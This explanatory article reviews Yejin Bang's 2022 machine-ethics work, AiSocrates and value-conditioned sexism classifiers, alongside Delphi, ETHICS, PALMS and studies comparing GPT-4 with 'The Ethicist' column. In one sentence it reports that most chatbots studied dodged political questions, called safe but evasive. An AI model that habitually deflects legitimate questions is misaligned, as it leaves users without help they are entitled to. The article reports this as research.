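# Yejin Bang's early work on machine ethics: answering ethical quandaries and classifying by stated values

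## What problem were Bang and her co-authors trying to solve?

Yejin Bang is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. In 2022, as a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), she was first author of two papers in machine ethics, which studies whether and how computers should handle moral questions. People disagree about right and wrong, both between and within cultures, but the best-known moral judgement system at the time gave one answer to each question. Bang and her co-authors wanted a system whose moral standard was written as text that a person could read and replace, and whose output would change to match.

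*Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes AiSocrates, a system that answers a moral dilemma from several ethical principles in turn. Twelve of the paper's thirteen authors came from HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research, and the other, Hayden Kee, from the philosophy department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The paper appeared at a workshop on AI for social good at AAAI 2023, a large general AI conference.

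In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (2022), Bang, Yu and colleagues train programs to judge whether a sentence is sexist according to a value stated in the input. The paper appeared in July 2023 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Bang and Tiezheng Yu contributed equally, and three of the six authors worked at Meta AI. According to a footnote, Pascale Fung of HKUST contributed to the original idea as part of a responsible-AI project for Meta AI.

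Fung is last author on both papers and a co-author of all 14 papers that the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, lists under *Yejin Bang*. In one of them, from 2021, Bang and her co-authors examined how chatbots deal with politics. Most chatbots changed the subject, which the team called safe but evasive. Bang's web page lists her interests as the evaluation of language models, value alignment, responsible AI and safety. She completed an internship at Meta's FAIR laboratory in Paris in April 2025.

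### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict the next word. It can write whole passages by predicting one word after another. Such a model can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. AiSocrates ran on Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters, and the classifier paper used OPT-175B, which has 175 billion. Both models predate ChatGPT. A classifier only puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email.

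Two common ways to get a language model to do a particular task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. In fine-tuning, developers change the parameters by training an existing model further on examples of the task. The difference matters for values because anyone can replace a value in a prompt by typing another one, but replacing a value learned through fine-tuning requires training the model again.

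### Delphi and the single verdict

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Users typed in a situation and got a short verdict. Delphi classified "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. On examples outside its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

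The public demo opened in October 2021 and drew over four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon found they could get it to make racist, sexist or pro-genocidal statements. Within days the website carried a disclaimer. Jiang's team themselves reported that it had judged genocide "okay" if it creates jobs.

Bang's team had a different worry, which would remain even if Delphi made no such blunders. Delphi gives its user one answer to a moral question, without the reasoning behind it or the opposing answer. Their example is the trolley problem: should you kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley? They report that Delphi answered "No". A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules, would agree, holding that killing is never acceptable. A utilitarian, who seeks the greatest good for the greatest number, would say yes.

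Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, had made the general case against Delphi a month after its release. They describe the training data as pairs of a situation s and a human judgement j. Training presumably adjusts the parameters to maximise the sum of log p(j | s) over all pairs, where p(j | s) is the probability the model assigns to the person's judgement. No term in that expression represents a moral standpoint. Where annotators disagree, the model can learn how common each answer is, but not what the disagreement is about.

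Jiang's team called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think rather than prescribing what they ought to do. Talat and colleagues replied that the model is no longer just descriptive once it outputs judgements on new situations, because a moral judgement is already a prescription. The variety of views in the training data then becomes a problem, because a single set of rulings can't contain contradictions the way a survey of opinion can.

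Averaging people's judgements doesn't help either. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, described by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which the mean of a crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. They consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a single weight that a scale can check. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model that learned from them could reproduce that prejudice as its moral standard. Societies have also changed their minds, about slavery for instance, through disagreement and debate, which an automatic verdict leaves no room for. Such a verdict also leaves it unclear who is responsible, since the crowdworkers have no control over what the model does with their judgements and the model cannot be accountable.

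Bang's team adopted this critique's demand for more than one perspective, but they did not follow it fully. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that do no moral reasoning and are made safe the way a seat belt makes a car safer, whereas AiSocrates writes moral arguments.

### How Delphi's authors replied

In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them. They wrote that treating the majority's view as binding would require a further argument, which they did not offer. They also called their critics philosophically mistaken about contradictory data, arguing that the judgements used to build a moral theory can conflict even though the finished theory must be consistent.

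Bang and her co-authors drew on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the pattern of many people's judgements about cases. He later added that people must also use general principles to correct those judgements. Philosophers call this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium.

The point about starting judgements is sound, though Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way these philosophers require. The comparison with a survey is weaker. The World Values Survey breaks its results down by country or region, so readers can see who thinks what, but a user of Delphi gets one sentence that leaves out the minority view. Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap in their open questions, which include whether a model could give several, possibly contradictory, judgements and whether it could be tailored to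 a particular value system. Bang's two papers try roughly these two things, and the revised Delphi paper cites the one on quandaries as follow-up work.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They state that Delphi's training judgements came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, and Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and others of low social standing. Further training on queries from the demo, with corrected answers, reduced this to 0.7%.

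They also built a hybrid version that combines Delphi's own predictions with ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill", and computes the verdict that best reconciles them. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Although Delphi was the leading bottom-up system, its makers ended up writing down some of the principles, so that a person can inspect and edit them. They conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday ethical decisions.

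### Named theories and hand-made values

Other researchers had already made the standard of judgement explicit, in ways that Bang's teams found useful but too limited. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test set of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Each part has its own task. In the deontology part, somebody asks "Could you walk my dog now?" and the model has to tell reasonable excuses from unreasonable ones. In the utilitarianism part, the model learns to score scenarios so that whichever of two scenarios people find more pleasant gets the higher number.

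ETHICS makes clear which theory is being applied, but its cases are deliberately easy. Hendrycks and colleagues collected examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, had several workers relabel each one, discarded those with low agreement, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This filtering is sensible for a test, which needs right answers to score against, but it leaves out the cases where the theories conflict. Because each part has its own scenarios, the dataset also never gives both a utilitarian and a deontological verdict on the same case.

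Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to change a model's behaviour directly. Working at OpenAI, they chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with those positions, using 40 to 340 words for each answer. The writer answered "What makes a person beautiful?" by saying that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

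Fine-tuning on those 80 texts was enough to bring the model's answers closer to the intended positions, according to human raters who did not know which model had written each answer. It also lowered measured toxicity. The largest models benefited most, and on most tests of general ability the fine-tuned model stayed within 1% of the original. A control model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia also became less toxic, but not by as much, so good prose alone does not explain the result.

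Solaiman and Dennison admit that their positions reflect only a US cultural perspective and that it would be hard to make such a dataset for every culture the models affect. Bang and colleagues object to the procedure itself. In PALMS, the developers define the values and train the model in one loop, adding examples where the results are poor, so defining a value becomes mixed up with teaching it. The positions are written down, but they are not part of the user's input, so someone with different values would need new texts and another round of training.

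### An adviser that prompts reflection

The AiSocrates team looked to moral philosophy for an alternative. In 2015 Savulescu and Maslen described a "moral artificial intelligence", software that would advise people according to moral criteria that its users supply. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea, starting from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time, information or attention. Somebody who cares about recycling may not know what a paper cup is made of, or where the contents of a particular bin end up.

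Their advisor would gather such facts, apply the user's principles to them and give advice of the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do this. It could also rank the options, or question a user who has never formulated a moral theory. Giubilini and Savulescu model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. They drop Firth's claim that such a judge's verdicts hold for everyone, so two users with different principles may get different advice. They argue that this respects each user's autonomy.

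Bang and colleagues cite these proposals, along with a 2020 proposal by Lara and Deckers, for the view that an AI system can broaden a person's reflection and still leave the decision to them. It can raise considerations that the person had missed because of their own biases. They call this approach Socratic, after the philosopher whom people now read to have their thinking challenged, and contrast it with an oracle's.

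AiSocrates only loosely resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, though. Their advisor applies principles the user already holds and picks the option that fits them best. AiSocrates brings in principles the user may not hold and does not indicate which should take priority. It is therefore less useful than their advisor to a person with settled convictions who needs facts, but more useful to one who cannot tell which conviction applies.

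It also avoids a criticism of artificial moral advisors described in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Critics say the idea assumes stable, universal moral principles, when people's values keep changing with experience and culture. On that view, such software should help people examine a dilemma and let them decide.

### Writing the value down

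In the notation of Talat and colleagues, Delphi estimates p(j | s), the probability of a judgement given a situation. Bang's two papers both add a term, giving p(j | s, v), where v is a principle or value in plain words. For AiSocrates, v is an ethical principle in the prompt and j is a passage of moral argument. For the classifiers, v is a sentence stating a belief, such as one about the roles of men and women, and j is a label.

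In both cases v comes from outside the model. Bang and colleagues expect a user or the existing literature on moral philosophy to supply it, and they want to keep the choice of v separate from developing the algorithm. If v changes and the situation stays the same, the output should change too. Experiments have to test whether it does, because the model's parameters still carry whatever moral attitudes it learned from its training text.

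## How does AiSocrates answer a moral dilemma, and how good were its answers?

AiSocrates first selects principles that bear on a dilemma, and a language model then argues from each. Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) presented the first version in *AISOCRATES* in May 2022, and their revised paper changed how the system picks its principles. In the main test, the system did slightly better than newspaper columnists in the May paper but slightly worse in the revised one.

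### Choosing the principles

AiSocrates takes a description of a situation and a question about it, then gathers candidate principles from three sources. One is a collection of about 300,000 rules of thumb tied to short everyday situations. For example, the rule "You have the right to prepare food when you need to" is tied to a situation in which somebody needs a noisy blender at 5am to make breakfast. AiSocrates looks for situations similar to the new dilemma and uses their rules. It measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

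Language models write further candidate principles for each dilemma. Other researchers had fine-tuned one of these models to produce rules of thumb. The remaining candidates are broad, hand-written statements of ethical theory, such as the consequentialist claim that the morality of an action depends on its outcome.

The revised system scores each candidate principle for relevance in two ways. It uses Sentence-BERT to compare the principle with the dilemma, and it asks T0, a model trained to follow instructions, whether the principle is relevant. The higher the probability T0 assigns to the word "yes", the higher the score. The system drops candidates below a threshold and passes one to three principles to the next stage.

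The May version always used two principles. It added a third score based on shared words, took the top-ranked principle, and then picked from the ten best candidates the one whose meaning was furthest from it. This step was meant to force a contrast, but it could still pair "You should avoid telling lies" with a principle praising honesty. When that happened, Bang and colleagues found, the model tended to give one answer with two justifications. In both versions a person can type in the principles instead, and the team considers only this option fit for real use.

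### Writing one answer after another

Jurassic-1 Jumbo writes the answers. Its prompt begins with two worked examples from a newspaper advice column, each with a reader's question, a principle and the columnist's reply. The columnists had not stated their principles, so the researchers inferred one from each reply. In one example, 15 households out of about 60 are ready to buy fire equipment and ask whether they must use it for neighbours who did not pay. The principle is that people have to share facilities for the safety of the greater number.

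For example, AiSocrates could answer the trolley problem using the deontologist's principle against killing first and the utilitarian's principle second. In the May version, the prompt contains worked examples, followed by the trolley question, the principle against killing and the opening words "According to the Principle,". The model continues the text and should argue against killing the one person. The system then adds "On the other hand, according to the principle of" and the utilitarian principle, and the model should argue for saving the five.

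If Q is the question, p₁ and p₂ are the principles and E stands for the worked examples, the model draws the two answers from these probabilities:

P(A₁ | E, Q, p₁)

P(A₂ | E, Q, p₁, A₁, p₂)

The model has A₁ in its input when it writes A₂, so the utilitarian passage can respond to the one before it. In the revised system, if there is a third principle, the model writes a third answer that depends on both earlier ones. The final text is these passages joined together, with no step that weighs them against each other.

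The team also ran a small case study for the May paper. They chose two principles by hand for each of five dilemmas, had the model answer from each principle separately, and asked a professional philosopher to assess the results. Most answers changed with the principle and fitted it. The model's answer on compulsory vaccination was yes under the principle that a smaller sacrifice is justified for the greater good, and it gave the sacrifice as an injury risk of 1 in 10,000. Under a principle that put individual freedom first, its answer was that governments should encourage vaccination but not force it.

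Answers often followed the principle less closely as they went on. In another dilemma, a hospital administrator works from home, never meets patients and is at low risk from Covid-19, but could get an early vaccine dose through their employer. The principle was "You should place your own self-interest above the collective interest." The model's answer was yes, take the vaccine, followed by the claim that refusing it would be selfish. A few sentences later, the answer included the advice to "think of yourself as helping others". The verdict still matched the principle, but by then the argument relied on the opposite one. The answer was also yes under the second principle, that it is ethical to accept what you are entitled to, so we can't tell from this pair whether the verdict depends on the principle.

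An answer about lockdowns, written under the freedom principle, moved even further from its starting position. It began by calling lockdowns unethical and ended by saying it was unclear whether the trade-offs were justified.

Bang and colleagues attribute the drift to length, since the model's text becomes less relevant to the question as it writes more. They also admit that the model repeats itself, and one answer about wearing masks contains the same sentence about public health decisions twice. Other answers are so generic that they leave out the details of the case, which made the team unsure how deeply the model had understood it. An example in their appendix supports that doubt. A woman writes that her daughter-in-law is hiding a husband's drug addiction from her own parents. AiSocrates says it is understandable that the husband's mother-in-law wants secrecy, although she is one of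 the parents who don't know about the addiction. The team tested the system only in English.

### The comparison with "The Ethicist"

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 1,295 questions and answers from "The Ethicist", a weekly *New York Times* column in which readers describe a moral problem and a columnist replies. They set aside 130 for testing and ran AiSocrates on them with no human choosing the principles. Annotators saw each dilemma with the columnist's answer and AiSocrates's answer, in random order and without knowing which was the machine's. They then said whether the first answer, the second, both or neither addressed the dilemma from multiple perspectives.

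| Which answer had multiple perspectives? | May 2022 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AiSocrates only | 33 | 30 |
| Both | 58 | 51 |
| Columnist only | 24 | 36 |
| Neither | 15 | 13 |
| Total for AiSocrates | 91 (70.00%) | 81 (62.31%) |
| Total for columnists | 82 (63.08%) | 87 (66.92%) |

The May version therefore led by 6.92 percentage points, a figure Bang and colleagues put in their abstract, and the revised version trailed by 4.61. Annotators also found 43.07% of the revised system's answers coherent and 64.61% justified, meaning that they gave reasons for their positions.

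A gap of 4.61 points is six answers out of 130. It comes only from the dilemmas on which annotators favoured one answer over the other, 30 for AiSocrates and 36 for the columnists. The standard error of the difference is √[(30 + 36) − (30 − 36)²/130] / 130, or about 6.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −16.8 to +7.6. The same calculation for May gives −4.4 to +18.2. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't show that either version was better or worse than the columnists. They don't show equality either, since the revised system could be 17 points worse and still produce this result. To claim equality, the team would have had to set beforehand the largest gap that would still count as equal, and then test enough dilemmas to rule out a larger one.

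The change of method could plausibly explain the drop from 91 answers to 81. The revised system no longer forces a contrast, so when only one principle passes the threshold, the model has only one standpoint to argue from. But the columnists' total also changed, from 82 to 87. If the 130 test questions were the same both times, so were the columnists' answers, which means the annotators alone can shift a total by several answers.

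### What the annotators were measuring

AiSocrates marks changes of standpoint with phrases such as "On the other hand" or "From a different perspective". An annotator checking for multiple perspectives may count such a phrase as evidence even if no new perspective follows. During the 2012 election, a New York Democrat asked whether it was all right to vote for Mitt Romney as a birthday present for a Republican mother. AiSocrates answered yes, because it shows love, and then suggested voting for Obama if the reader thought him the better candidate. After "From a different perspective", it again recommended voting for the best candidate and added that Romney would cut taxes for everyone. The answer contains two positions, but the phrase introduces one it had already given. Deleting such phrases before annotators see the answers would show how much the phrases affect their judgments.

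The columnist called the birthday vote "kind of a dumb idea" and said that people can vote for any reason they like. Bang and colleagues present this as a case where their system did better, though they concede that some readers' questions have only one responsible answer. The revised paper gives covert filming as an example. For questions like that, a second perspective may be a fault, but answers still score higher on the measure for including one.

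The comparison is also less demanding than the paper implies. Bang and colleagues call the columnists professional philosophers, but their collection runs from May 2006 to November 2021, and non-philosophers wrote the column for more than half of that time. Randy Cohen, a comedy writer, wrote it until 2011, followed by the journalist Ariel Kaminer and, from 2012 to 2015, the essayist Chuck Klosterman. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah joined in 2015, at first as part of a panel. Klosterman almost certainly wrote the answer about the birthday vote.

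The revised paper gives 55% as the share of incoherent answers that were still justified, which appears to be a slip. The totals imply that 33 of the 74 incoherent answers were justified, or about 45%, and that 55% is the share that were not. The May paper has a similar problem. It gives 27.27% as the share of AiSocrates answers without multiple perspectives, but no whole number out of 130 produces that percentage, and the counts in its table give 30%.

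The researchers also tried ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, here the columnist's reply. In the May version, the average score for shared pairs of neighbouring words was 3.56 out of 100. But a good answer based on a different principle will use different words, so a low score is weak evidence of poor quality. Bang and colleagues compared answers with unusually high and unusually low scores, and found that 75% of each group included multiple perspectives. They concluded that the score was of no use for this task.

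### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against the same column

Later researchers compared much stronger models with the column, which Appiah was by then writing alone. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas published between May and August 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included Appiah's replies. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his columns as a style guide and adjusted the prompt until its answers matched his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's averaged 343.

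Some raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the averages were nearly identical. People recruited online gave Appiah 5.05 and GPT-4 5.06, and a panel of experts, made up of academics and clergy, gave them 4.94 and 4.92. Other raters saw both answers, unlabelled, and had to choose one. The online group picked GPT-4 in 311 of 517 choices, or 60%. MBA students chose it 135 times to 128 and the experts 61 to 49, but neither difference was significant. About 50 people made the 517 online choices, so those choices are not independent, but the online group's preference for GPT-4 held in a later analysis that allowed for differences between raters and between dilemmas.

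That analysis appeared in a larger study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said they would prefer AI advice to a human expert's in 27.4% of cases. The other two groups read both answers and found GPT-4's more useful in 46.8% of cases when the sources were named and 53.7% when they were hidden. Part of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from the wording, since the first group chose whose advice they would like and the others chose the more useful text. The last two groups answered the same question, so the difference between them shows that people rate the same text lower when they know a machine wrote it.

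Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two co-authors tested GPT-4o on 50 "Ethicist" dilemmas in a study published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 American raters judged its advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance, the closest of these qualities to what Bang's team wanted, did not differ significantly. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data covers the period when some of those columns were published, so the model may have learned from Appiah's answers to them.

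GPT-4's results were clearly better than AiSocrates's. In 2022 annotators found fewer than half of AiSocrates's answers coherent, and a year later a panel of experts rated GPT-4 level with a well-known philosopher. Still, usefulness is different from breadth. Appiah's column usually ends in advice, and GPT-4 was instructed to write like him. Terwiesch and Meincke recognized that averaging the ratings penalizes controversial advice, and that a person might learn more from several conflicting answers, including one terrible and one superb. They left that experiment to others, although Bang had already tried something like it with AiSocrates.

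### Do raters reward the style?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objects to the whole procedure. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he said it is wrongheaded to trust the average verdict of crowdworkers who read quickly over an answer Appiah had thought about at length. In the same article, Terwiesch conceded that good advice is hard to separate from persuasive delivery. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its advantage.

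The sharpest dispute is over an experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 299 American adults ten pairs of moral explanations, each pair with one by GPT-4 and one by a university student. The raters, who did not know the sources, judged GPT-4's explanations more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. When they were told afterwards that a machine had written one of each pair, they could usually tell which, and about 70% named word choice and length as clues (Dolan, 2024, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style, which is plausible because the experiment did not match GPT-4's and the undergraduates' explanations for writing style.

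Style is a less convincing explanation for the Wharton experiments, where the researchers deliberately matched length and format and GPT-4 still did at least as well. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) also suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. Its participants preferred GPT-3.5 models' justifications in hard personal dilemmas but humans' justifications when little was at stake, and adding typos to make the machine's text look human did not remove the preference. If only polish mattered, it should have helped in the low-stakes cases too. Style probably accounts for some of the ratings, but no experiment so far has cleanly measured how much.

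Some differences in style also affect the substance of the advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared the language of human and AI advice on online questions. People used about five expressions urging action for each one that validated feelings, while the models used about one urging action for every four that validated feelings. Meincke and colleagues noticed something similar in four of their 20 dilemmas. Appiah said plainly what to do, GPT-4 stayed abstract, and people became less keen on the AI advice once they had read it.

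High ratings also don't necessarily mean that advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to a human or an AI adviser before deciding how much money to donate. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but those who talked to it donated about as much as those who talked to a human or to nobody. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, so a system meant to confront users with principles they don't hold may seem more manipulative to them.

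### Testing for several viewpoints

Researchers still rarely test what AiSocrates was built to do. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference answer. Only 13 tested whether a prompt could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, and only 10 tested whether a reasonable person could hold the model's verdict.

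Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, came closer. They had four models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, analyse 51 research ethics cases under five headings, including historical and theoretical perspectives. The models caught the main points of each dilemma but lacked the experts' depth. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.35 to 0.38 for perspectives, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for their introductions. But these scores measure similarity to an expert's text, partly through shared words, so a model would not score higher for raising a sound consideration the expert had left out. Bang's team had the same problem with ROUGE.

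More capable models do not necessarily give more balanced answers when not asked for balance. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested several OpenAI models on the trolley problem 1,000 times each. GPT-4o gave mixed answers, while o1-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, approved of sacrificing the one person 99.2% of the time.

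## Can a classifier judge a text by a value it is given?

AiSocrates writes free text, so people had to read each answer to see whether it followed from its principle. A classifier is easier to check because it outputs one of a few labels. In their other 2022 paper, Bang and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a text is sexist according to a value written next to it. The best classifier labeled 74% of test items correctly when it had been trained on the same values, but 58% when the values were new.

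### One text, opposite labels

The classifier receives a text and a stated value and labels the text sexist, non-sexist or not applicable. Not applicable means the value isn't relevant to the text. For each of 19 categories of sexism, including role stereotyping, victim blaming and the pay gap, the team wrote a value and an opposing counter-value, for a total of 38.

For role stereotyping, the value is "Men and Women are equally capable for any role." The counter-value is that men and women differ biologically, so some roles suit women better. Suppose a text says that women make better nurses than surgeons. The correct label is "sexist" under the value and "non-sexist" under the counter-value. If the stated value is instead that men and women should earn the same for the same work, the correct label is "not applicable." An ordinary sexism classifier takes only the text as input, so it gives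 the same label in all three cases.

### Training small models on a large model's writing

A classifier like this needs thousands of examples labelled under many different values. Bang's team had OPT-175B write most of them. In each prompt, the team named a value and a label, told the model to generate a relevant text with that label, and included five example texts picked at random from ten they had prepared by hand. OPT-175B continued the list with a new text, which the team labelled as the prompt had specified.

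In the second step, the team fine-tuned three much smaller language models, ALBERT, RoBERTa and BART, on 10,722 samples. They called the results VA-ALBERT, VA-RoBERTa and VA-BART, with VA for "value-aligned". If s is the text, v the stated value and j the correct label, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(j | s, v)

over all samples. Apart from v, this is the objective Delphi presumably had, since minimising the negative of a sum maximises the sum. Because v is part of the input, the same text can have two different labels without any contradiction in the data.

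This kind of transfer from a large model to a small one is an example of knowledge distillation. It meant that training the classifiers took little computing power, since one graphics card could go through the whole training set in two to ten minutes. Unlike PALMS, this method lets a user type in another value, provided that the classifier can work on a value that was not in its training data.

### Accuracy and weighted F1

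The test set contained 17,720 items, each a text paired with a value. Accuracy is the share that a classifier labels correctly. The main measure, weighted F1, starts from two numbers for each label. Precision is how often the classifier is right when it uses the label, and recall is how many of the items that should have the label it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

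and weighted F1 averages the three labels' scores in proportion to their number of items. A classifier that never uses one of the labels scores zero on it, so it can have decent accuracy and a poor weighted F1.

| Classifier | Weighted F1, values seen in training | Weighted F1, unseen values |
|---|---|---|
| VA-BART | 74.36 | 55.94 |
| VA-RoBERTa | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| VA-ALBERT | 70.75 | 53.14 |
| Best baseline in each test | 58.80 | 45.97 |
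| OPT-175B, prompted directly | 54.78 | 30.23 |

Some baselines were the same small models fine-tuned on a limited set of human-labelled examples. For others, the team enlarged that set with software that rewords existing texts. They also gave OPT-175B a few labelled examples and had it label the test items directly. It did far worse than the small classifiers trained on text it had generated. The team's explanation was that generating text is closer than labelling it to what a language model normally does.

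In their abstract, Bang and colleagues report that their models beat the baselines by "at least 15.56%". This is the difference in points between 74.36 and 58.80, and the relative gain would be about 26%. Only VA-BART leads the best baseline by that much. VA-RoBERTa leads it by 15.02 points and VA-ALBERT by 11.95. The claim is unchanged in the abstract published at TrustNLP in 2023.

### How good was the generated text?

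The quality of the texts varied greatly by category. When people checked samples from two categories, they judged 69.44% of the pay gap texts to be both sexist and relevant, but only 25% of the internalised sexism texts. VA-BART scored above 90% on the pay gap and comparatively poorly on internalised sexism. Internalised sexism may also be harder to judge. Its counter-value is that women cannot be sexist, so the label depends on who is speaking, which a short text may not reveal.

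The classifiers learned mostly from the generated texts, even though these were noisy. When the team removed the human-labelled examples from the training data, VA-BART lost 1.65 points, VA-RoBERTa lost 0.63 and VA-ALBERT improved slightly. Only 0.01% of the generated texts shared more than 80% of their vocabulary with any test item, so the classifiers had not simply memorised the test. VA-BART and VA-RoBERTa stopped improving beyond 200 generated samples, presumably counted per value or category. Bang and colleagues suspect that the noise in the extra samples cancelled out their benefit.

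A larger generator helped, though less steadily than the team suggest. VA-BART scored 66.50 with texts from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, 66.44 with the 6.7-billion version and 74.36 with the 175-billion version. With the Jurassic models, the score rose from 69.89 at 6 billion parameters to 74.24 at 178 billion. The team acknowledge that relying on such a large model makes the work hard to reproduce, and offer the smaller generators as an alternative with "comparable results". "Comparable" is generous for OPT, since the smaller models score about eight points lower, which is about half of VA-BART's lead over the best baseline.

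The prompt's wording also affected the results. Five templates gave VA-RoBERTa scores between 70.60 and 74.31, and the template that worked best for OPT-175B was not the best for a smaller Jurassic model. The team tested the method only in English and only on sexism, and they expect it to be harder to apply in languages that large models handle poorly.

### A shortcut that ignores the text

The researchers assigned the test labels by rule rather than having people judge each text under each value. For example, a text about victim blaming is labeled sexist when paired with the value for that category, non-sexist when paired with the counter-value, and not applicable when paired with an unrelated value.

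This rule means a classifier could do fairly well without reading the text. It could answer "sexist" whenever it sees one of the 19 values and "non-sexist" whenever it sees a counter-value. It would then get every sexist and non-sexist item right and every not-applicable item wrong. Bang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this strategy, but it would be about 66.7%, because about a third of the items carry each label.

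It labels half of all items "sexist", and that label is correct for a third of all items, so its precision is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8. "Non-sexist" also gets 0.8, and "not applicable" gets 0. The weighted F1 is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or 53.3 on the table's scale.

The baselines trained on human labels score close to that, and so does OPT-175B at 54.78. These scores are no evidence that the models had learned to apply a value, although the models may not have ignored the text, since other mixtures of errors can produce the same totals. Comparing the new method with them is therefore a weak test of it.

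VA-BART clearly does more than use the shortcut. It beats the text-blind classifier by 21 points on weighted F1 but only about 7 on accuracy, because the classifier's failure on one label lowers its F1 more than its accuracy. To score this well, VA-BART must often detect that a value is unrelated to the text, but that only requires comparing topics. A model that matches topics and has memorized which of the 38 statements are counter-values could get every test item right without determining whether a text conflicts with a belief. Including inoffensive texts on the same topics would have made the test much stronger, because the value alone would then not determine the answer.

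### Values the classifiers had not seen

The test on unseen values is the most informative experiment in the paper, because a model that has memorised the 38 statements still has to read a new one. The team picked three of the 19 categories at random, kept them out of training and tested the classifiers only on those.

VA-RoBERTa did best, with a weighted F1 of 56.60, 3.3 points above the text-blind score. Its results had a standard deviation of 6.56 across training runs. Its accuracy was 58.13%, below the 66.7% that a text-blind classifier would reach if it could tell new values from new counter-values. All three VA models still beat every baseline, so they had learned something that carried over to new values.

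Phrasing may account for part of what carried over. Nine of the 19 values contain the words "not acceptable" or "not allowed", and none of the counter-values do. A classifier could use those words to guess which side a new statement is on. Rerunning the classifiers with the texts deleted would show how much they rely on such cues.

The drop from the main test is also hard to interpret. OPT-175B's accuracy fell to 32.97%, the level of guessing, and a loss of fine-tuning can't explain this because the model had none. Either the examples in its prompt had helped it in the main test, or the three categories were unusually difficult. Difficult categories would also explain some of the VA models' drop. Repeating the experiment with other categories held out would distinguish between the two explanations.

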